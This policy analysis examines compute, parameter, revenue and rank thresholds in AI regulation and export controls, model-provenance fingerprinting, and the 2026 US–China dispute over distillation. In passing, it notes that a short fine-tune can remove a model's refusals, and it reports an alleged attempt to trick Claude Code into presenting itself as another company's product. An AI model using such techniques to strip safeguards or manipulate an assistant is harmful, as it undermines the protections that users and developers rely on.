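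### Counting parameters

Anyone with the weights file can check whether a model meets a parameter threshold, which is one clear advantage over a compute threshold. An export inspector with a copy of Model A, for example, can add up the sizes of its tables and get 2.2 trillion parameters.

The parameter count is a much weaker guide to what a model can do. Model B's developer could have used the same 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train 250 billion weights on 80 trillion tokens, which would have halved the parameter count without necessarily making the model worse. A developer facing a 2-trillion threshold can also build a model with 1.95 trillion weights and lose very little capability. A social network's recommendation system, meanwhile, can have trillions of weights, mostly in lookup tables for users and posts, and pose none of the dangers the drafters had in mind.

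A rule that counts parameters must also choose between total and active weights. Model A is either four times or one-sixth the size of Model B, depending on the choice. The total count suits a rule about theft or export, because the thief or customer receives the whole file.

### Revenue and spending

SB 53 adds a second test, based on revenue. It defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year (Counsel Stack). According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers that meet only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report, while large ones must also write and publish a full account of how they manage catastrophic risks. The revenue threshold was originally $100 million, and legislators raised it to address opposition to the bill, according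 to another Assembly analysis (2025).

Revenue is a reasonable guide to which developers can afford the paperwork, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model's weights would be if stolen. It also produces some odd results. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing doesn't count as "large" unless its affiliates have enough revenue. A company whose revenue grows from $400 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 doesn't become "large" until 2028.

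Other bills have based their thresholds on spending instead. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes Michigan's House Bill 4668, which has no compute threshold and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. SB 1047 would have required both 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. A chip that completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second needs about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 of them, which costs about $139 million at $2 an hour, not far above the cost threshold. At $1 an hour, training the same model costs $69 million, which is below the threshold. A spending test is also open to dispute over whether to include salaries and failed training runs.

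The Reason Foundation worries that developers will face a patchwork of definitions if more states write their own. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with frontier AI laws so far: California, New York and Illinois.

### China's Announcement No. 48

China's draft of October 16, 2026 combines the compute, parameter and rank tests. Its annex covers any large model that meets at least one of them: 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion parameters or a place in the global top ten. A developer therefore can't avoid coverage by choosing a design with few active weights, as Model A's developer could in California.

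The draft would revise China's existing Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. The Ministry of Commerce proposed 40 additions under the country's foreign trade law and technology trade regulations, with 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 would be prohibited from export and 26 restricted. Companies need a licence to export restricted technology.

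One of the proposed bans would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive state data. Another would cover AI agents that serve national defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work. Because the state is concerned with the data or the customer in these cases, a count of computing operations would be a poor way to identify the models and agents.

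Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, but the revision followed months of discussion. In July, RANE (2026), citing Reuters, described meetings in which officials and Chinese AI companies discussed restrictions that might include open-weight models. The October draft is narrower because it excludes technology already in the public domain.

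That exclusion matters most for the parameter test. TIMEWELL (2026), a company blog, gives reported sizes of about 2.8 trillion parameters for Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 and about 2.4 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3.8, which Alibaba had previewed. Both are above 2 trillion, but the control would not apply to any weights the developers have published. It could still apply to a stronger checkpoint they have not published.

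#### The registration duty

The proposed bans and licences have no force yet, but a temporary duty to register exports took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, the announcement requires anyone exporting a listed technology to register first on the Ministry of Commerce's website, but it does not require them to get approval. The duty also covers exports already under way on October 16. Exporters must state who they are, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price.

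Registration applies when the exporter transfers ownership of the technology abroad or licenses it for use there. It also applies when a foreign person or company becomes the owner or actual controller of technology inside China. If an American company bought the Chinese developer of Model A, for example, the sale could require registration even if the weights stayed in Beijing. The ministry can add further cases by notice.

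The draft thresholds therefore already have a legal effect. A company that wants to license an unpublished model to a customer in Singapore has to decide now whether the model meets one of the three tests, although the ministries may still change the tests. The comment period closed on November 15. By early December the ministries had not announced a final catalogue, so the registration duty still applied.

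#### The top ten

A rank test is attractive because it adjusts as the technology changes. If training becomes ten times more efficient, a test that covers the ten best models will still cover the ten best, and legislators won't have to amend it.

The weakness of controlling only the ten highest-ranked models is that a model's status depends on what other companies do. Suppose a model ranks eighth when its developer signs a contract with a foreign customer. Three competitors release better models the following week, and it drops to eleventh before delivery. Somebody has to decide which date counts, which tests produce the ranking, and whether versions of the same model count separately. If they do, and the three leading developers each list four versions, they fill all ten places and the fourth developer's best model is outside the control. A company could also keep a model out of the rankings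 by not submitting it for testing.

A government can avoid these questions by naming specific models. According to RANE, the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models on June 12, 2026. Naming models means nobody has to calculate anything, but developers can't know in advance whether their models will be covered.

### Capable models below 10^26

The best evidence that a threshold of 10^26 operations now misses important models comes from Anthropic. On December 4, Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, including some that had advanced the frontier.

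SB 53 may still cover Anthropic. "Most" allows for a model above the threshold, and a company needs only one to be a frontier developer. But if someone stole a Claude model below the threshold and a death resulted, the act's provision on stolen weights would not apply, however capable the model was.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish drew the same conclusion about policy, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 FLOPs alone had already left an incident involving the model-sharing website Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.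 That makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly affect other companies, although Anthropic can't see its competitors' figures.

Much of the slippage comes from better training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. A new model with that capability would then fall below both California's threshold and the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

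The sixfold rate probably doesn't hold for everyone. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help large training runs much more than small ones. In a hypothetical example, one design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A university laboratory with a few dozen chips would gain much less from such a method than Anthropic does. This difference offers little reassurance for thresholds between 10^25 and 10^26, because every developer in that range already works at a large scale.

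Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This is weaker evidence about a training threshold because it concerns the price of running a finished model, which better chips can lower even when training takes as many operations as before.

### Whether Anthropic's count matches California's

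SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Kaplan's article is mainly about pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, so a reader could reasonably suspect that Anthropic had left out the later stages.

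It seems that it hadn't. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish said the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. This account is second-hand, but the stages it mentions match those that SB 53 lists.

A smaller uncertainty is whether to count the compute used in reinforcement learning to generate the many answers the model is then trained on. Generating takes about $2N$ operations per token, because it needs only the forward pass, while training takes $6N$. If the developer trains on every generated token, counting generation adds a third to the compute for this stage. If the developer keeps only a quarter of the tokens, generation takes $8N$ operations for every $6N$ of training, and counting it more than doubles the stage's compute.

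A model might use 5 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for learning during the later reinforcement learning stage, a total of 8 × 10^25. Counting the operations used to generate the text it learns from in that later stage, with three-quarters of the generated tokens discarded, raises the total to 1.2 × 10^26, above the 10^26 threshold. SB 53's phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning seems to include generating this text. The 4E091 note excluded the "collection and curation" of training data, and an exporter could have argued that generating the text fell under that exclusion. Anthropic may have counted either way. Kaplan added, according to backslashN's quotation of the article, that in many cases the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, and those models would probably stay below the threshold on any reading.

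### What a compute threshold still does well

Supporters of compute thresholds reasonably reply that a developer can know before training begins whether a model will be covered. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that developers set a "compute budget", a fixed number of operations, at the outset. They can therefore hire guards, encrypt storage and apply for licences before the weights exist, whereas a test of the finished model can only be run afterwards.

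Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists what California's Department of Technology must consider when it reviews the definitions. The factors include whether a developer can tell before training that the act will apply, how complicated it is to tell, and whether people outside the company can verify the answer. A compute threshold does well on the first two.

It also does well on the third if the outsider can see the company's records. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips. A company can't easily hide a cluster that size from an auditor who has its rental contracts and electricity bills, even if the auditor never sees the weights.

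The public is in a much worse position to know how much compute a model used. Epoch AI's database of notable models, described by Our World in Data, has no training compute figure for about half of them, including many of the newest leading ones. The highest estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, more than nine times California's threshold. According to McCandlish, as reported by IT之家, outsiders had generally overestimated the figures for Claude. Laboratories usually keep such numbers secret for competitive reasons. While SB 53 was going through the Assembly, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits that was to start in 2030, so the law doesn't require anyone to audit compute, even though it is easy to audit.

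The Claude figures mostly bear on where to set the compute threshold. They don't show that compute is useless as a test, because a threshold of 10^25 operations would still cover models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. But reaching 10^25 takes only about 3,200 chips running for 90 days, or roughly $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the lower threshold would also bring in much smaller companies. A revenue test is most useful here, since it can spare those companies the heavier duties. Anthropic's proposal has the same effect because it is limited to large developers.

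### Measuring what the model has learned

Laboratories are also discussing *pretraining loss*, which directly reflects better algorithms. It measures how badly a model predicts text, and researchers often express it as perplexity. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If better training raises that probability to one in two, the perplexity falls to 2, however many operations the improvement took.

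Kaplan's article responds to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories voluntarily adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A law based on loss would need a standard body of text on which to test every model, since some text is easier to predict. Loss also doesn't reflect what models learn through reinforcement learning, which includes much of what they know about writing code and solving scientific problems, so the thefts of two models with the same loss could have very different consequences.

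### Which way to move the threshold, and who may move it

Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. Training methods improve, so dangerous capabilities become possible with fewer operations, and developers keep building larger models, so more of them cross the threshold. According to Our World in Data, the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that SB 53 could come to cover many more developers because of this growth.

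The right correction depends on the rule's purpose. To cover only the leading developers, a threshold of 10^26 has to rise with the size of training runs, to about 1.8 × 10^27 after two years. To cover every model that can do what a 10^26 model does today, it has to fall to about 2.8 × 10^24. The first figure is more than 600 times the second.

The export rule leaned towards the first aim. A technical note let the effective threshold rise with the best published model but barred it from falling when algorithms improved. SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, such as help with biological weapons. That risk does not shrink when a more powerful model exists elsewhere, so California has the stronger reason to lower its threshold.

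California can't quickly change which developers SB 53 covers. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General do so by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with an annual report from the California Department of Technology, which can only make recommendations. The department accepted public input for its review until June 1, 2026. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November 18 press release from the Governor of California, recommends mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, along with independent testing. These would apply below any compute threshold, but they are also only recommendations.

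The EU's system is more flexible. The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new act of the European Parliament, although Parliament can object. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as test results or the number of users, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. This flexibility gives developers less certainty, since one that trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations can't be sure the model won't be designated. California's developers have a firmer number, but if the sixfold estimate is right, a recommendation that takes a year to become law takes effect when the same capability needs only a sixth of the operations.

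## Deciding when altered weights still count: fine-tuning, compression and distillation

Anyone with a copy of a regulated model can retrain it, compress it, blend it with another model or rearrange its numbers. A rule about weights therefore has to specify whether the resulting file is still legally the same model. Comparing the numbers in the two files often gives the wrong answer.

### The same model in different numbers

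Take a toy model with two *hidden units*, which sit between the inputs and the output. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(1x_1 + 2x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(3x_1 - 1x_2), \quad y = 0.5h_1 + 0.25h_2$$

For the inputs 1 and 2, the units give 5 and 1, and the output is 2.5 + 0.25 = 2.75. The file stores the six weights in the order 1, 2, 3, −1, 0.5, 0.25. If an engineer swaps the two units, the order becomes 3, −1, 1, 2, 0.25, 0.5. Every position now holds a different number, but the model adds the same two terms in the opposite order, so the swap doesn't change the output for any input.

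Rescaling also changes the weights without changing the result. Doubling the first unit's incoming weights, to 2 and 4, makes it give 10 instead of 5, and halving its outgoing weight, to 0.25, keeps the product at 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. Most large language models use a slightly different kind of unit, but engineers can swap and rescale those as well. Neither change requires training. Reordering alone offers many versions, since the number of ways to order 1,000 hidden units has 2,568 digits.

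A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, can't match altered weights to the original because it changes after any edit, as Thakur and Khoury note in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026). *Cosine similarity* is less sensitive to small edits. It is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and usually close to 0 when long lists are unrelated. The original toy file and the swapped one score only 0.15, although they are the same model in every way that matters to a user.

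Cosine similarity works better for identifying quantized copies, in which almost every number has changed slightly. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) compared a 4-bit copy of the open-weight model Mistral-7B with the 16-bit original. The two scored 0.998, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

But a fine-tuned model can score just as high. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports 0.998 for a finance version of Meta's Llama 2, fine-tuned on 5 million tokens. Quantization is meant to preserve a model's behaviour and fine-tuning to change it, but the score cannot be used to distinguish them. A small change in the weights can matter a great deal, as when editing one weight in the loan model turned a refusal into an approval.

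Behaviour is no better as a legal test of identity, because two companies can independently train models that give similar answers. Lawmakers have mostly looked instead at the file's history, particularly how much training someone has added to an existing model.

### Rules that count the added training

Export entry 4E091 did not control published weights, so the Bureau of Industry and Security needed a rule for unpublished models that companies built from published ones. The bureau excluded these models unless the additional training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25% of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2". It is unclear whether the 25% refers to the original training or to the total.

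Suppose a company downloads a published model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and trains it with another 3 × 10^25. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, above the 10^26 threshold, so the company needs the exclusion to export the new weights without a licence.

If the percentage refers to the total, the limit is

$$0.25 \times 1.2 \times 10^{26} = 3 \times 10^{25}$$

The added training equals but does not exceed this limit, so the model is excluded. If the percentage refers to the original training, a quarter is 2.25 × 10^25, which is below the 2.5 × 10^25 floor. The floor therefore applies, and the model is controlled because the added training exceeds it.

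The note's definition of operations includes both pre-training and "any subsequent training", which supports the first reading. The floor supports the second, because courts try to avoid interpretations that leave part of a text with no effect, and the floor would have none on the first reading. Only models with a total of at least 10^26 operations were controlled, and a quarter of that is 2.5 × 10^25, which is already above the floor.

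The bureau's preamble adds to the confusion by giving the floor as 2 × 10^25. Suppose the company had added 2.3 × 10^25 operations instead. On the second reading, the regulation's floor would exclude the model. Under the preamble's lower floor, the limit would be a quarter of the original training, or 2.25 × 10^25, and the model would be controlled. The regulation would normally prevail over its preamble, but an exporter shouldn't have to work that out. A drafter could avoid the whole problem by writing "25 percent of the operations used to train the published model".

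The European Commission's guidelines cover when somebody who modifies a model takes on the duties of its provider, the EU's term for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. In the example, 3 × 10^25 is exactly one-third of 9 × 10^25, so the company does not become a provider. This threshold matches the first reading of the American rule because added training that makes up a quarter of the total is always a third of the original.

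The result can change if the original developer keeps its figures secret. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that a modifier who neither knows nor can estimate the original compute must use a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The company in the example would then face a limit of about 3.3 × 10^24, which its added training exceeds nine times over. (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists these fallback figures as if they were the ordinary test, which could lead a reader to apply the wrong limit.)

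The Commission's test applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further training by the original provider never produces a new model, however extensive it is, while an outsider who crosses the one-third threshold becomes the provider of a new model. Two identical files could therefore have a different status depending on who did the training. The difference makes some sense because the original provider already has duties for the whole model, while the outsider takes on duties only for the modification.

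A chain of modifiers is harder to deal with. If three companies in turn each add 2.5 × 10^25 operations to the model trained with 9 × 10^25, each stays below one-third, but together they add the equivalent of 83% of the original training compute. If the test is applied to each company separately, none of them becomes a provider.

California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed compute threshold to decide when a fine-tuned model counted as a new one. Its "covered model derivatives" included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that these derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations or more, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and made whoever did the fine-tuning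 its developer. The threshold was 30% of the original training compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations but only 3% for one trained with 10^27, so responsibility for the larger model would have passed to the modifier after much less fine-tuning relative to its original training.

SB 53 has no separate category for derivatives. It counts the compute used for both the original training run and any changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", in the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. The example model, which used 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, therefore seems to be a frontier model.

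It is less clear that the company is a frontier developer. The act defines one partly by how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use", and the company itself used only 3 × 10^25 operations. Read literally, the act could leave a frontier model without a frontier developer. But if the original training counted toward the company's total, it would also count toward the total of a hobbyist who briefly fine-tuned a published model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Counting only each person's own training avoids this, and most of SB 53's duties would then fall on companies that can carry them out.

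| Rule | Limit | Published model of 9 × 10^25 with 3 × 10^25 added |
|---|---|---|
| 4E091, percentage of the total | 3 × 10^25 | Excluded, exactly at the limit |
| 4E091, percentage of the original | 2.5 × 10^25 | Controlled |
| EU guidelines, original compute known | 3 × 10^25 | Company is not a provider, exactly at the limit |
| EU guidelines, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | Company becomes a provider |
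| SB 53 | total above 10^26 | Frontier model, but perhaps no frontier developer |

All these rules handle swapping, rescaling and quantization reasonably well. A 4-bit copy of a covered model has the same training history as the original, so it stays covered. The bureau made this explicit for weights produced abroad, with a note that listed quantization as an example of further training. (Ordinary quantization involves no training, so the conclusion was more sensible than the description.)

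Counting operations can miss small changes with large effects. A short fine-tune that removes a model's refusals might use a millionth of the original compute, which would fall below any percentage threshold. The Commission accepts this because it wants most people who adapt models not to take on a provider's duties. A rule about dangerous capabilities would need to be based on the fine-tune's effects.

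Compute thresholds are also hard to apply to merged models. People often average the weights of two fine-tuned models to combine their strengths, which takes almost no computing power. Suppose both models come from the same base, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, and each was fine-tuned with another 10^25. Adding the two models' totals gives 1.2 × 10^26, but this counts the base twice. Counting it once gives 7 × 10^25, which is below the 10^26 threshold. Drafters should specify which count applies, since merging is common on Hugging Face.

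### Counting the teacher's training

A technical note to 4E091 also required developers to count some operations from other models. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations used to train it as well.

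Take a student model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on unpublished outputs of one closed-weight teacher. The teacher's own training took 8 × 10^25. One-fifth is above 10%, so the student's official total is

$$5 \times 10^{25} + 8 \times 10^{25} = 1.3 \times 10^{26}$$

plus whatever it took to generate the data. If the two models have equally many active weights, generating a token takes a third as many operations as training on it. That adds about 3.3 × 10^24 and brings the total to 1.33 × 10^26. The student is over the threshold, even though neither model would be on its own.

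If only 9% of the operations had used the teacher's outputs, the total would have been 5 × 10^25. Publishing the outputs before training on them would also have kept the teacher's training out of the total, because the note covered only unpublished data. Using three unrelated closed-weight teachers might have worked too, if the outputs of each were used in only 9% of the operations, because no single model would pass 10%. But the note's next sentence, on data from multiple models, could be read as adding the shares together, in which case only the training of the most heavily trained teacher would count toward the total.

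The rule was also too broad for small students. A company might train a model for phones with 10^21 operations, half of them on private outputs from a closed-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The phone model would be treated as if it had also been trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and would probably need an export licence, although it might be able to do very little. The note counted the computing power used to train the teacher, but a small student can learn only part of what a large teacher has learned.

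Enforcing any of these rules depends on the developer's records, because a weights file doesn't list the operations or the data that produced it. When the records are missing or false, an investigator can try to work out from the weights themselves which earlier models they were derived from.

### Testing whether one file descends from another

Developers set a new model's weights to random numbers before training starts. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, used this to build a statistical test of whether two models are independent. Two models are independent if their training began from separate random numbers, even if everything else was the same.

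The order of the hidden units in a model is arbitrary, set by those starting numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning preserves it. The simplest version of the test measures how similar two files are, then repeats the measurement 99 times, shuffling the hidden units of one file each time. If the original order gives a closer match than all 99 shuffles, the p-value is 0.01, meaning that independent models would produce such a result 1% of the time.

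Zhu and colleagues tried this test and two more sensitive versions on 21 models with the same architecture (210 pairs). The tests found all 69 related pairs, and the more sensitive versions gave p-values too small for ordinary software to represent. One of the related models had been trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2, or 37.5% of Llama 2's own training. An outsider who did that much training would exceed the EU's one-third threshold and count as the provider of a new model, but the weights would still clearly show the model's ancestry.

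The tests also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, descended from Llama 2. But anybody can defeat these tests by reordering the hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a more robust test, which uses the two sets of incoming weights that each hidden unit has in many language models. The test matches the two models' units using one set, matches them again using the other, and checks whether the results agree. Reordering moves both sets together, so it doesn't affect whether the results agree. This test distinguished related from unrelated pairs and still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch, but its error rate has no mathematical guarantee.

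Thakur and Khoury use a trick that makes swapping and rescaling irrelevant. In the toy model, multiply each unit's incoming weights by its outgoing weight, then add the results:

$$0.5 \times (1, 2) + 0.25 \times (3, -1) = (1.25,\ 0.75)$$

Doubling the first unit's incoming weights from (1, 2) to (2, 4) and halving its outgoing weight from 0.5 to 0.25 leaves their product unchanged at (0.5, 1). Swapping the units only changes the order in which their products are added. The researchers calculate products like this for each layer, remove a pattern that most trained models share, and compare what remains.

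The method's score separated every related pair from every unrelated one in two sets, one of 52 pairs and one of 45. Among ten public models, it also correctly identified three as descendants of Llama 2 and seven as unrelated. These results are encouraging but not enough for a prosecution, because the models in the two larger sets were tiny by current standards. The language models among them had about 30 million weights. The method also works only if both models have the same number of layers and the same width.

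Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that identifies a model's parent without downloading every file in full. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. They tested it on 15 public models with documented parents. It identified the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one to find, and made no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated candidates. For merged models, it can also estimate how much each parent contributed, in one case to within about one percentage point.

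Zero errors in 107 comparisons is a good result, but a tool with a 1% false-match rate would also achieve it about a third of the time. If that were the true rate, a regulator who compared one protected model with all of the nearly three million models on Hugging Face would wrongly flag about 29,000. The tool is much safer for checking a single model that an investigator already has other reasons to suspect.

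### Which model came first

Most of these tests show only that two models are related. Either could be the parent, or both could descend from a third. If two companies accuse each other of copying, the investigator needs to know which model, if either, was derived from the other.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, add a third model from the same family to identify the parent. If the parent is at (0, 0) on a map and two fine-tuned children are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the directions from the parent to the children are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. From the first child, the directions to the parent and the other child are 45 degrees apart, so the similarity is 0.71. The model with the lower score is probably the parent.

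This rule put 95.3% of parent and child pairs in the right order across 176 language models in 16 families. It can fail when two children moved in similar directions, as they might after training on similar data. Li and colleagues checked the results against what developers had declared on Hugging Face, so a false declaration would have been treated as true. The rule is wrong nearly 1 time in 20, which is too often for it to decide a case without support from dated files or training logs.

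### When only the outputs are available

A company suspected of copying a closed-weight model will rarely hand over its own weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, instead test whether two models' answers agree more often than those of unrelated models do. On more than 600 models, 90–95% of the matches the test reported were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true matches. Li and colleagues later ran the test on their own collection, where it found 146 of 160 related pairs and made one false match in 2,400.

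Tests that use very little output are much weaker. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) used only the single token each model tends to produce and identified the correct family for 59.5% of 163 models, compared with 18.4% by chance.

Outputs can also be misleading. When Zhu and colleagues compared models' predictions for the next token, Code Llama, a programming model that Meta built from Llama 2, looked less like Llama 2 than two unrelated models did. Distilling another company's model can lead to the opposite mistake, because the student model learns to answer like the teacher without receiving any of its weights. Matching outputs are therefore weak evidence that anyone stole a weight file, though they are a reasonable ground for asking a court to order access to the suspected model's weights.

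| Test | What it needs | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, basic tests | Both files, same architecture | All 69 related pairs found | Swapping hidden units |
| Zhu and colleagues, sturdier test | Both files | Separated related and unrelated pairs | No guaranteed error rate |
| Thakur and Khoury | Both files, same depth and width | No errors in 52 and 45 pairs | Mostly tiny models |
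| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples from both files | 13 of 13 parents, no false matches in 107 | Deliberate evasion |
| Li and colleagues | Three related files | Right direction in 95.3% of pairs | Similar fine-tunes |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Outputs only | 146 of 160 pairs, 1 false match in 2,400 (re-run) | Distillation may look like copying |

### Why a match may not settle a dispute

In July 2025, an anonymous group accused the Chinese company Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) measured how widely the weights in each layer spread around their average, which gives a curve from the first layer to the last. The two models' curves had a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied the accusation, and the repository holding the group's analysis later went offline.

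According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued for days about the correlation of 0.927 before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, which ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. The match looks suspicious against that range, but nobody neutral was in a position to rerun the analysis. A correlation between two short curves also carries less information than a comparison of billions of individual weights, so the case against Huawei was plausible but unproven.

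Some methods may detect similar training data instead of common ancestry. *Transformers Are Born Biased* tested this by taking two models with different random starting points and continuing to train both on the same text. Existing fingerprinting methods did not reliably distinguish the true descendant from the unrelated model, and their results largely followed the subject matter of the training data. That would be a serious problem in court, because competitors often train on the same public text.

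This problem affects some methods more than others. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, and their tests did not wrongly identify the models as related. An expert witness should therefore be able to show that the test used passes a similar control.

The other difficulty is that people may deliberately disguise a copied model. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) notes that methods based on weights work best when the copy keeps the shape and arrangement of the original. Bin Adil and Aamir accept that attackers have defeated fingerprints that researchers once thought robust, and their tool runs several kinds of comparison to make evasion harder. Failing to find a match is therefore weak evidence that a model was not derived from another. When the tool does find a match, it reports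 only that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model and makes no accusation.

A law could make it easier to tell whether a model was built from another developer's weights by requiring developers to keep dated checkpoints and training logs. An independent developer could then show how it trained its model from random initial weights, and a company that had started from someone else's weights would have to forge months of records to claim the same.

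### Distillation leaves no copied numbers

None of the weight tests is meant to detect distillation, which Bin Adil and Aamir call "invisible to weight forensics". If a developer starts a student model from fresh random weights and trains it on a teacher's answers, the two sets of weights are independent under Zhu and colleagues' definition. Thakur and Khoury class the two models as unrelated even if the student imitates the teacher perfectly.

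A legal definition tied to copied numbers has the same gap. Someone who distils a closed-weight model does not remove its weights, so SB 53's provision on exfiltration doesn't apply. The Commission's one-third test is about modifying an existing model, and a student trained from scratch is probably not a modification. The model clause proposed earlier would not help either, because it excludes anything a model calculates while responding to users. (If the student begins as a copy of somebody's open-weight model, it remains a descendant of that model, but not of the teacher.)

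The gap became a diplomatic dispute in September 2026, when three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint cybersecurity advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

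They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to how the companies got access and how much they took. The companies allegedly used proxy services known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions, and shared premium subscriptions between teams of developers. The advisory says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

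Some details are hard to reconcile. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. R1 came out in January 2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released that August and September. The agencies may have meant later updates to R1 and V3, but Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside the period they give. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI publishes for anyone to download. These problems make the lists unreliable as evidence about any particular model, but they don't refute the main accusation.

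China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral and common practice, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning also objected to "unfounded accusations" but had not read the reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

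The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the advisory mainly cites breaches of the American companies' terms of use, which are contracts. But in the reply Xinhua reports, the ministry does not address the proxy services. Its comparison with American companies is also incomplete, because the Chinese models it mentions are open to foreign companies, while Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access from China and forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models.

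The two governments also disagree about how much the Chinese models depend on distillation. The American agencies described distillation as central to the companies' work, while Mao credited China's advances in AI to self-reliance in science and technology and to open cooperation.

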